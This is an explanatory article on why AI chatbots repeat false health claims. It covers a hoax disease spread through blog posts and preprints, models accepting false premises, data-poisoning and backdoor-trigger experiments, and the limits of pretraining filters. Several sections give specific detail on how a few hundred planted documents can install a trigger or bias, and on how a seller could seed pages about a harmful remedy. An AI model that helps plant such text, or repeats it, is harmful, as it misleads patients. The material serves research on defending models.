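The chatbots were repeating the claim about the made-up disease before the fake papers existed. Two blog posts were enough to produce the false answers, so a search-based system can repeat false claims even without an elaborate forgery. Retellings still tend to concentrate on the papers. *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), from the Slovak broadcaster ta3, for instance, introduces the disease as one with symptoms, scientific texts and a history.

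Training is unlikely to explain answers that came 29 days after the posts. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train, not counting the work before and after. But a search engine can index a new page within days, and it would return that page first for a word that appears nowhere else.

The chatbots might instead have made up an answer from the name alone, as models often do. In a 2025 experiment, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, gave six models 300 short patient cases that each contained one invented test, sign or disease. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers accepted the invented detail or elaborated on it. Telling the models to use only clinically validated information cut the average from 66% to 44%.

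A guess based on the name "bixonimania", though, would probably have been wrong. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, and Osmanovic Thunström chose it so that any doctor would realise no eye condition could have that name. Gemini nevertheless connected bixonimania with blue light, as the posts did. Unless the question had already mentioned screens or sore eyes, the chatbot almost certainly got this connection from the web.

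Answers from 2026 are much harder to trace. By then the posts and preprints were nearly two years old, so developers could have included them in the training text of several generations of models. The false claim had also reached the medical literature through a paper in the journal Cureus, in which researchers in India cited one of the preprints. Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026. Before then, even a chatbot that drew only on published journal articles could have found apparent support for the disease.

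In Nature's own checks that spring, ChatGPT said bixonimania was probably invented, then a few days later called it a proposed medical condition. The change probably came from different search results or from the randomness in how models choose words, because new training usually takes longer. Now that Nature has reported on the hoax, a chatbot that searches for the word will find many pages explaining it, so a correct answer today may show only that the chatbot found a news story.

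Bixonimania was harmless, and the advice to see an eye specialist did no damage. But a company selling a corrosive paste could use the same method. It would need a distinctive product name and a couple of web pages. Until someone published a warning, the company would be the only source on its product.

### False advice in clinical language

Omar and colleagues then tested whether a false claim is more convincing in some kinds of text than in others. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in February 2026. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that it covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing health misinformation, but HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The researchers put the false text into the prompts, as a retrieval system would, and the models did not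 search the web.

The researchers took some of the text from real hospital discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home, and inserted one false recommendation into each note. HLTH describes a note that told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, a home remedy that could delay treatment for a serious bleed. Other false claims came from social media posts and from short cases written for the study.

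The models accepted the false claim in about 32% of the basic prompts. The figure was about 46% for discharge notes and about 9% for social media posts. OpenAI's GPT models did best, while the worst model accepted more than 60%. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, told HealthExec that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46% and 9% seems to support this, but the two kinds of text differed in more than style. Myths that circulate on social media are often well known, and the models' training data will have included many rebuttals of them. The recommendations in the discharge notes were new, and each appeared among true statements about a patient. It is also reasonable for a model that summarises hospital records to rely on what a doctor wrote.

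Another part of the experiment is better evidence about wording, because it kept the claims the same and changed the argument around them. The researchers added ten kinds of faulty reasoning, one at a time. Most made the models less likely to accept the claims. Arguing that a claim must be true because everyone believed it lowered acceptance from about 32% to about 12%. An appeal to authority, in which a supposed expert endorsed the claim, raised it to about 35%. A "slippery slope" argument, which predicts a chain of disasters if people ignore the advice, raised it slightly less.

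If the same applies to folk remedies, the models may be fairly good at resisting them in their traditional form. A post saying that every grandmother in the village swears by an orange powder appeals to popularity, the argument that made models most sceptical. Models might accept the same claim more often in a letter from a "consultant paediatrician". But the appeal to authority added only about three percentage points, so a medical title alone probably makes little difference. Most of the risk in the discharge notes may have come from the accurate medical detail surrounding the false advice.

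Sellers can imitate that too, since generative AI can turn a sales claim for black salve into a case report with plausible test results. The experiment did not include such text, so it would be worth testing models on the same remedy claim written as a forum post, a sales page and a clinic letter, with the facts held constant.

The study also bears on post-training, which may have taught a model to be wary of sales talk and well-known myths but not to check what a medical text says. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, another of the researchers, calls for safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. Checking claims about a new remedy would require a reliable source that covers it, which may not exist yet.

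### Questions with false premises

A user's question can also introduce a false claim. In the audit by Jia and colleagues, questions that assumed a claim was true roughly tripled the share of answers supporting it. The audit could not show whether the models had learned the correct facts but answered in line with the question anyway.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* describes an experiment using common drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol). The researchers told each model that a brand had dangerous new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take the generic drug instead. The request makes no sense because the two are the same medicine, so anyone who followed the note would keep taking the drug they were trying to avoid.

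GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the note for all 50 drugs. The small version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, wrote it for 47. The large version of Llama 3 refused most often, but in fewer than half of cases. The models contained the necessary information but did not use it. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Small changes to the request made a large difference. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to first recall what they knew about the drug, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and explained why. A patient is unlikely to add such a reminder, but a company can put one in the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation.

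Patients' questions often contain subtler mistakes. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues wrote 585 questions about cancer that each contain a false assumption, such as that a particular cancer can't be treated once it has spread. In the first results, published in 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each corrected the assumption in no more than 30% of their answers. The researchers had looked for questions that models get wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary questions should be lower. But this type of error is dangerous, because someone who wrongly believes that medicine has nothing more to offer, and isn't corrected, has a strong reason to try Gerson therapy.

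Retrieval may protect people from their own false premises, which somewhat complicates the view that retrieved pages and the wording of questions are both to blame. In 2023 Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi asked three systems about health claims, using questions that ranged from neutral to confident that the claim was true. InstructGPT agreed with 32% of the false claims, ChatGPT with 26%, and BingChat, which searched the web, with 23%. As the questions became more confident, InstructGPT and ChatGPT agreed considerably more often, whether or not the claim was true, while BingChat's answers changed much less.

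A likely reason is that searching for a well-known false claim brings up fact-checks, which give the model evidence against what the user confidently asserts. Search would not have helped in this way with bixonimania in April 2024. The three systems also differed in ways other than web access, so a fairer comparison would test a single model with search on and off, using both neutral and loaded questions. Without such controls, it is easy to blame the wrong cause, and in real cases even a transcript is rarely available. For example, doctors who treated a man for bromide poisoning after he had consulted ChatGPT about replacing table salt never saw the conversation.

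A model's tendency to accept a premise comes partly from training, and further training can reduce it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this by training GPT-4o mini and the small Llama 3 further on 300 example requests about drugs. Both models then rejected nearly all new illogical requests, including some unrelated to medicine. They still answered reasonable requests, and their scores on general tests barely changed.

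## How much false text it takes to change a model

The three views differ first on whether a few thousand bad pages among billions can change a model. The correlations that Jia and colleagues found can't settle this, but *data poisoning* experiments can test it directly. In these experiments, researchers plant false or harmful text in the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

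### False medical articles in The Pile

The best-known medical experiment of this kind is reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It used The Pile, a popular open collection of web pages, books, computer code and medical research from the PubMed archives. Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, but a significant number come from unchecked web pages in Common Crawl.

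The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write false medical articles in the style of research papers, averaging about 600 tokens each. It wrote 50,000 articles for each of three subjects (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications), with 5,000 for each targeted term. Each set of 50,000 cost less than $100.

They then trained models from scratch on The Pile, replacing part of it with these articles. Seven models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was a clean baseline, and the other six took 0.5% or 1% of their tokens from the false articles. The articles on one subject totaled only about 30 million tokens, so the six models probably trained on each article five to ten times. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, using much smaller shares of false text.

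To measure harm, researchers gave each model the opening words of a passage, such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety", and people judged what the model wrote next. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the targeted topics. According to TechSpot, they also did so on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

False text about vaccines significantly increased harm when it made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%. This probably means percentage points, since people reading a few hundred passages could hardly detect a relative change that small. If so, the false text led to about one more harmful answer in every twenty.

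That is a small effect, and the test may have exaggerated it. Five of the ten openings about vaccines mentioned risks, dangers, side effects or what the vaccine "may cause", which could lead to more alarming text than a neutral question would. The models also had no post-training, so the results may not apply to a finished chatbot.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on two tests of general language ability and several medical tests, including questions from American and Indian medical exams. A developer who relied on these scores would not have noticed that anything had changed. The result is not very surprising, because false text about vaccines can affect only the few exam questions that concern vaccines, and models this small probably get many of the questions wrong anyway.

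The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three attempts to repair the 4-billion-parameter models, none of which significantly reduced the harmful text. The researchers told one model to follow the best evidence and avoid harmful answers, and gave it relevant PubMed abstracts. They gave another further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Models that have learned to follow instructions might respond better to such directions and to the abstracts.

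### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

The researchers had more success checking the finished answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "drug X may treat disease Y". Software had extracted the graph's 416,302 facts about 21,706 medical concepts from PubMed. GPT-4 breaks an answer into statements of the same form. Another program then matches each statement to the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, and rejects it if the graph doesn't link those concepts in that way. If the statement is negative, such as "aspirin does not treat" a certain kind of stroke, the program rejects it if the graph does contain the link.

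The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score was therefore 85.7%, but its overall accuracy was only 78.1%. Given these figures, about 71% of the test passages must have been harmful, and the check must have wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if just 7% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

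The check should reject some false claims about folk remedies, even if the product is new. The graph contains nothing about brindleroot, for example, so a claim that the tea treats kidney infections should fail. For the same reason, the check would also reject the poison centre's accurate statement that the tea damages the liver. An answer that leaves out the danger would probably pass.

### What 0.001% means in pages

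A share of a corpus is easier to judge as a number of pages:

pages = share × tokens in the corpus / tokens per page

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles. The articles therefore averaged 500 tokens, or roughly 375 English words. The table uses the same length for other corpora.

| Corpus | Tokens | 0.001% in tokens | In words | In pages |
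|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues' larger models | 105 billion | 1.05 million | 0.8 million | 2,100 |
| C4 | 150 billion | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 3,000 |
| Dolma | 2.3 trillion | 23 million | 17 million | 46,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 5.9 trillion | 59 million | 44 million | 118,000 |

A company with a language model could produce 118,000 pages, far more than one herbalist could write. A web crawler would also have to collect the pages, and they would have to pass through data cleaning without being removed. The experiment skipped both steps by putting the articles straight into the training data.

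The table is based on the assumption that the share of false text is what matters. Alber and colleagues made the same assumption when they estimated that it would take 40,000 false articles to change a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. They didn't train a model that large, so the estimate is an extrapolation. If the number of false pages matters more than their share, a large corpus protects a model much less than the last column suggests.

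### Why a trigger needs so few documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues presented evidence that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produce nonsense.

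Adding 250 documents to the training data was enough to change models of every size tested, but adding 100 was not. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the smallest share that Alber and colleagues found harmful.

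The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could teach any model that a poison is a cure. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so every document that contains it teaches the model the same thing. A false claim about a medicine competes with all the accurate text about that medicine, and a bigger corpus usually contains more accurate text.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 accurate pages about a remedy and someone adds 250 false ones, so that 20% of the pages about the remedy are false. A corpus twenty times the size, with the same mix of subjects, would have 20,000 accurate pages. Adding 250 false pages to it would make about 1.2% of the total false, and reaching 20% would take 5,000. In either corpus, the documents added to teach a model a trigger would make up all the text containing that trigger. Since training pushes a model's predictions towards the proportions in its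 text, we should expect the number of documents needed for a trigger to stay about the same as the corpus grows, while the number needed for a false belief increases.

A new remedy with an invented name falls between the two, because almost no text contradicts the seller's pages. The name could then work much like a trigger, except that the patient would supply it innocently by asking about the product. A model might still be cautious because of what it has learned about similar products.

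Triggers may also not last. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a different trigger, which switched the model from English to German, gradually lost its effect. They did not test whether their triggers would survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had earlier found that a trigger for gibberish could survive post-training when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, but a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive even at 0.1%.

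### Planting a false belief

Fewer experiments have tried to change what a model says on a subject without any trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted conversations that favoured one product over another or got a simple fact wrong, such as which of two American states is larger. The models still tended to give the planted answers after post-training. But they tested this only with planted text making up 0.1% of the training data, a hundred times the smallest share in the vaccine experiment.

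Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested lower shares in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text favouring one carmaker over a rival at shares of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before post-training, the larger models were about as biased as the smaller ones, particularly at the higher shares. After post-training on example answers, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This supports the view that post-training holds back bad advice, although a preference between two carmakers is very different from a belief about a poison.

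Some developers now have another model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues also tested this practice and found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

Other researchers have added false facts to models that had already finished training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before the model's answers matched a false fact. Absurd facts, such as a wrong law of gravity, needed more documents, and the model tended to abandon them when the researchers asked it to look for errors. Plausible ones often survived several rounds of argument.

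Models learned the false facts better when the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing experts, made no clear difference. This suggests that if anonymous bloggers consistently repeat a plausible claim about a folk remedy, models could learn it about as well as if it carried a professor's name.

The number of documents, 2,000, happens to match the number of articles in the vaccine experiment, but the methods differ too much to treat it as a threshold. Slocum and colleagues mixed their false documents with only an equal amount of ordinary web text, so the false claim appeared far more often in the training text than it would in pretraining. Results also vary between models. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The rate at which that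 model accepted false facts rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

### Scattered errors and one consistent false rule

Most disputed health claims have both true and false pages about them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which answer a model favours when true and false ones are equally common. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the results here come from a later revision that withdrew some of its claims.

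Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, each wrong solution had a random error in one of its steps, while in the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One rule was to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so 3 × (2*x* + 5) became 6*x* + 5 instead of 6*x* + 15.

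To see which solution a model favoured, Krestnikov calculated

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong solution))

where *P* is the probability the model gives to a solution. A model that just copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong one would flatter the model, because scattered errors divide their probability among many different answers. In the same models, that simpler comparison picked the correct solution 87.4% of the time.

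The models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were scattered. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, that share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long, both about chance. Larger models showed the same pattern. At 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 56.6% with scattered errors and 49.3% with a consistent false rule.

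When all the errors came from a single rule, the models preferred whichever answer was more common. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong.

Krestnikov first thought the truth had an advantage because one true rule is simpler to learn than many unrelated mistakes, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not. The advantage was also modest, and in the main experiment it was absent in models with fewer than 86 million parameters. One consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose to the correct answer, and Krestnikov doesn't know why.

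Black salve may fit the consistent case, since its sellers repeat the same few claims, including that the paste spares healthy skin. If the analogy holds, training on web text won't filter out these claims just because they are false, and the balance between endorsements and refutations will matter a great deal. A plant whose promoters each say it cures a different ailment would be more like the scattered errors, and those claims should be less likely to affect a model's answers.

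The analogy is also weaker because a false rule in algebra gives an answer to thousands of new problems, while a claim about one paste answers only questions about that paste. Another of Krestnikov's tests comes closer to this situation. It used Wikipedia paragraphs in which software had swapped names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan". The models didn't favour the original paragraphs in that test either.

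Medical facts also support each other in a way that those paragraphs could not. A model may have learned from thousands of pages that corrosive chemicals burn skin, and that knowledge counts against the sellers' claim even if no page mentions black salve. General knowledge like this would help less with greta or azarcon, because a model would have to learn from some page that the orange powder contains lead.

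Web pages also carry clues about their origin, which Krestnikov's matched solutions did not. A model can learn that online shops praise a remedy and hospitals warn against it, and so predict both kinds of page correctly. Post-training can then teach it to answer the way hospitals do, so a finished chatbot should do better than the 50% in the experiment suggests, at least for remedies that hospitals have written about. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

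### From planted text to ordinary misinformation

Nearly all of these experiments used text that researchers had written or generated to be false. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) instead used misleading Facebook posts by real people about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

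After training on the false posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve questions did not mention arson. But the false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, more than 1,700 times the smallest share in the vaccine experiment.

The models often kept the story of the arrests but lost the inflated number. A model could similarly lose a seller's invented success rate and still describe the paste as a cure. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on false capital cities, and found that some still named the right capital when asked directly but made more mistakes in a game that depended on it. Auditors who ask only whether a remedy works could therefore see a model reject the claim and miss its effect on other advice, such as what to keep in a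 family medicine cabinet.

Ordinary misinformation can reach the quantities used in these experiments. Jia and colleagues estimate that about 46,000 documents in Dolma endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. The table lists the same number of pages for 0.001% of that corpus. Their estimates for the other claims were lower.

Ordinary misinformation about a famous claim should do less damage than an equal amount of planted text. Alber and colleagues added false articles without rebuttals, whereas Dolma contains about twice as many documents disputing the autism claim as endorsing it. Planted articles are also more uniform than the posts of thousands of unconnected people, and the experiments with Slocum's documents and Krestnikov's false rules both suggest that consistent text makes a model more likely to adopt a false claim.

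An obscure remedy has far fewer pages about it than a well-known one, but they may all repeat one seller's marketing text, and nobody may have written a rebuttal. The poisoning experiments give good reason to think that a model could learn from such pages despite the size of the training corpus. They don't show how often this happens, because none of them combined realistic proportions of claims and warnings about a folk remedy with the full post-training of a commercial chatbot.

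## Whether to remove hazardous text before training

If a model can learn about an obscure remedy from a few pages by one seller, a developer could try to delete those pages before training, which is called data filtering. Filtering costs little compared with training, and a model can't learn a claim from a corpus that doesn't contain it. But the right pages are hard to find among billions, because pages that sell a remedy and pages that warn against it use many of the same words.

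### How filters choose pages

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes the main kinds of filter. Developers use simple rules about length and repetition. They also use blocklists, which remove every page that contains a listed word. The original C4 used a public list of obscene words. Many developers also train a classifier, a small model that scores each page, and remove the pages on the wrong side of a threshold.

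Developers train a quality classifier on text they consider good, often Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, and it scores other pages by how closely they resemble that text. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, was trained on forum comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group.

The threshold can matter as much as the classifier. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. When Longpre and colleagues applied Perspective to C4, a threshold of 0.95 kept 98% of the text and one of 0.3 kept 61%.

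Neither kind of score measures truth, so a polite article praising brindleroot tea could pass both, while a furious post from someone whose liver failed could score as toxic. Longpre and colleagues found that medical papers from PubMed got low quality scores, apparently because they look unlike the classifier's examples. A strict quality filter might therefore drop a study that contradicts a remedy while keeping a blog that recommends it.

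### What standard cleaning lets through

Some people who object to AI companies copying the web now deliberately feed crawlers false text, which lets researchers test the usual cleaning steps. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies such text. Three researchers checked a sample by hand. Of 158 text documents, 110 had at least one defect, usually broken logic, and about 42% stated a made-up fact.

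The researchers then ran the text through their own reproductions of three public cleaning pipelines. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of it, the pipeline for FineWeb, a newer collection, kept 13.0%, and the one for DCLM-baseline, which rejects nearly everything, kept 0.1%. Most of the removals came from a rule that most words on a page must contain a letter. This rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so even the low figures don't show that the pipelines detected the errors.

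A fourth pipeline let through 93.6% of the computer code from the same service and 95.0% of real code. Cleaning reduced the share of defective code samples from 66.5% to 65.2%.

Classifiers trained to recognise quality did no better. The one used for DCLM-baseline put 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its cut-off, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar classifier, which rates educational value, favoured the Poison Fountain text because it imitates technical documentation. When the researchers built pages of meaningless text, the FineWeb pipeline kept 91.9% of them when each paragraph ended with a full stop, and 16.4% without the full stops.

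None of this text was about health. But a remedy article written in ordinary paragraphs would satisfy the rule that filtered out most of the technical text, so it would probably pass more often than Poison Fountain did. The large AI companies may have private checks that these public pipelines lack.

### Removing a whole subject

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has to build a filter for the subject itself. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result for this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons.

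One team began with 24,453 documents on the subject and had a language model extract key terms for a blocklist. A simple word search then kept the training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, which were about 92% of the total. A classifier screened the rest and removed those it labeled hazardous, using less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

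Anyone can retrain an open model, so the researchers also tested whether theirs would learn the missing material when trained further on about 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models made safe only after pretraining.

However, the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering the training data would therefore not stop a chatbot from repeating a seller's page it had just retrieved. It could make this more likely, because a model trained on no text about the remedy would have less information to check the page against.

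Bad health advice is harder to filter out of training data than hazardous biology. The biology text contains technical terms that most web pages never use, whereas a page about brindleroot uses common words such as "tea", "kidneys" and "nature". A developer can also delete everything written about making a pathogen more infectious, including criticism of such work, and lose little, because hardly anyone needs a chatbot to discuss it. With a remedy, the developer wants to delete the seller's page and keep the poison centre's, but both name the same plant and the same illness.

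O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Folk remedies involve both. A filter might well remove the precise claim that black salve spares healthy skin, but a model could still pick up a habit of writing warmly about anything herbal from thousands of harmless pages about chamomile.

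A blocklist of names would find most text about dangerous challenges. But if that text is mostly warnings, deleting it would remove little encouragement to try them. A model that had never seen the name "penny challenge" in training might answer that it is a party game, although it could still identify the danger if the user described the stunt.

### A model that knows no medicine

A developer who can't tell good health advice from bad might consider removing all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this as an experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, which small models can't learn well enough for a test to show the effect of filtering.

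They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In one version they removed every document that a classifier labelled as medical. In two others they filtered individual tokens, either by replacing each medical token with a placeholder or by letting the model read it without learning to predict it.

Filtering single tokens is more precise than deleting whole documents because medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so deleting the obviously medical ones leaves a lot of medical text behind. It also removes non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in the deleted documents were medical.

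To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford calculated

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, removing documents slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of about 30, and replacing tokens slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. An unfiltered model could have matched the token-filtered model's poor grasp of medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computing.

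The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. The computing needed for training grows with about the square of the number of parameters when the training text grows too, so the largest model in the series would have used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A ratio of 7,000 therefore seems to extend the trend beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. It is much clearer that both methods became more effective in larger models and that filtering tokens beat filtering documents at every size.

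The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost almost nothing in other subjects. The researchers also asked the largest models questions that the public often searches for, and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judge the answers. According to the paper's text, models trained with token filtering answered correctly about ten times less often, but the caption to a chart of the same results gives a figure of up to twenty times. Removing documents instead of tokens reduced the models' accuracy less.

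The wrong answers were often fluent. Asked how adults get botulism, a rare and dangerous poisoning caused by bacteria, one model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another said that lung cancer could be cured and recommended "regular lung cleaning" and keeping the lungs out of sunlight, which is effectively a new folk remedy. The model had lost the facts about cancer but could still write in the style of a health article.

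These models were very small, and a larger one might answer "I don't know" more often if post-trained to do so. But post-training can't easily get a model to explain a danger that was missing from its pretraining data, such as the lead in an orange powder.

Defining the subject to be filtered is also a problem. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine covered symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, but left out wellness, public health, pregnancy and childcare. A filter built on it would tend to remove a clinical page about lead poisoning, but might keep much of a parenting forum where someone wrote that a powder containing lead had settled her baby.

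### Filtering by what a page recommends

The alternative is to remove only the pages that endorse a dangerous remedy. Suppose a crawl contains 9,000 pages that take a side on dangerous remedies, of which 3,000 endorse them and 6,000 warn against them. The support ratio, or the share of these pages that endorse the remedies, is 33%, close to the average that Jia and colleagues found in Dolma. Removing the endorsements would leave the 6,000 warnings.

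A developer trains a classifier to find endorsements. Its recall is 80%, so it catches 2,400 of the 3,000 endorsements and misses 600. Its precision is 75%, so those 2,400 are three quarters of the 3,200 pages it flags, and the other 800 are mistakes. Suppose the mistakes are all warnings, which is likely enough, because a good warning often begins by repeating the seller's claim.

The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the developer lowers the threshold, which raises recall to 95% and cuts precision to 50%. In the other, the filter removes 90% of all pages about the remedies, whether the pages support or oppose them.

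| Filter | Endorsements kept | Warnings kept | Warnings lost | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 33% |
| Removes endorsements | 600 | 5,200 | 800 | 10% |
| Same, with a lower threshold | 150 | 3,150 | 2,850 | 5% |
| Removes the whole subject | 300 | 600 | 5,400 | 33% |

Filtering out the whole subject leaves fewer endorsements than the first classifier does, but it doesn't change the support ratio. If that ratio affects what models say, as Jia and colleagues' results weakly suggest, even a mediocre classifier that distinguishes endorsements from warnings is better than a very good subject filter. If the number of endorsements matters more, the subject filter is better.

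The totals don't show what happens to individual remedies. Brindleroot had four endorsements and one warning. The classifier has a 20% chance of missing each endorsement, so there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that it misses at least one. It also wrongly removes 800 of 6,000 warnings, or 13%. If these errors are independent, there is about an 8% chance that the training data will contain only praise for brindleroot. The same would happen to about 80 of every 1,000 remedies with four endorsements and one warning.

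Precision would also fall if the classifier read the entire crawl, just as screening tools raise mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. If the classifier read another 100 million pages on other subjects and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, precision would drop from 75% to about 2%. The wrongly flagged pages would probably include many hospital pages about the same illnesses, so losing them would matter more than losing a random 0.1% of the crawl. That is a good reason to start with a blocklist, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and run the classifier only on pages that mention a known remedy. However, a blocklist can't include a product that nobody has reported yet.

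The invented classifier has an F1 score of 0.77. Rathi and Radford's classifier for medical documents scored 0.94 on web pages, but it only had to recognise the subject. Judging whether a page recommends a remedy should be harder, particularly if the page is written to look like a neutral review.

Rathi and Radford also switched some labels at random to test the effect of labelling errors, and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In larger models, a lower threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it also somewhat impaired everything else the models learned. When filtering began 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective, so a developer can't make up for hazardous text earlier in the corpus by filtering only the last part.

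### Keeping the bad text

Some researchers think developers should leave harmful text in the corpus, because a model has to know what it looks like to avoid it. Early evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the fewest toxic passages but were the worst at recognising toxic writing. The models that recognised it best were trained on a corpus with some of its *least* toxic pages removed. By analogy, a model that had never read a sales pitch for a miracle cure might fail to spot one in a retrieved page.

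Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an explanation. Inside a model, a concept often corresponds to a direction in the numbers that the model computes as it reads. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*

An entanglement value near 1 means that a concept almost coincides with another, so suppressing one would also damage the other. In a tiny test model, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

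The researchers then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, adding posts from 4chan, an abusive online forum, in amounts up to 25% of the total. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was after different treatments, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means pushing the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
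|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding toxic text made the untreated model worse but improved the treated models. With steering, the improvement was greatest at about 10% toxic text and shrank when the researchers added more.

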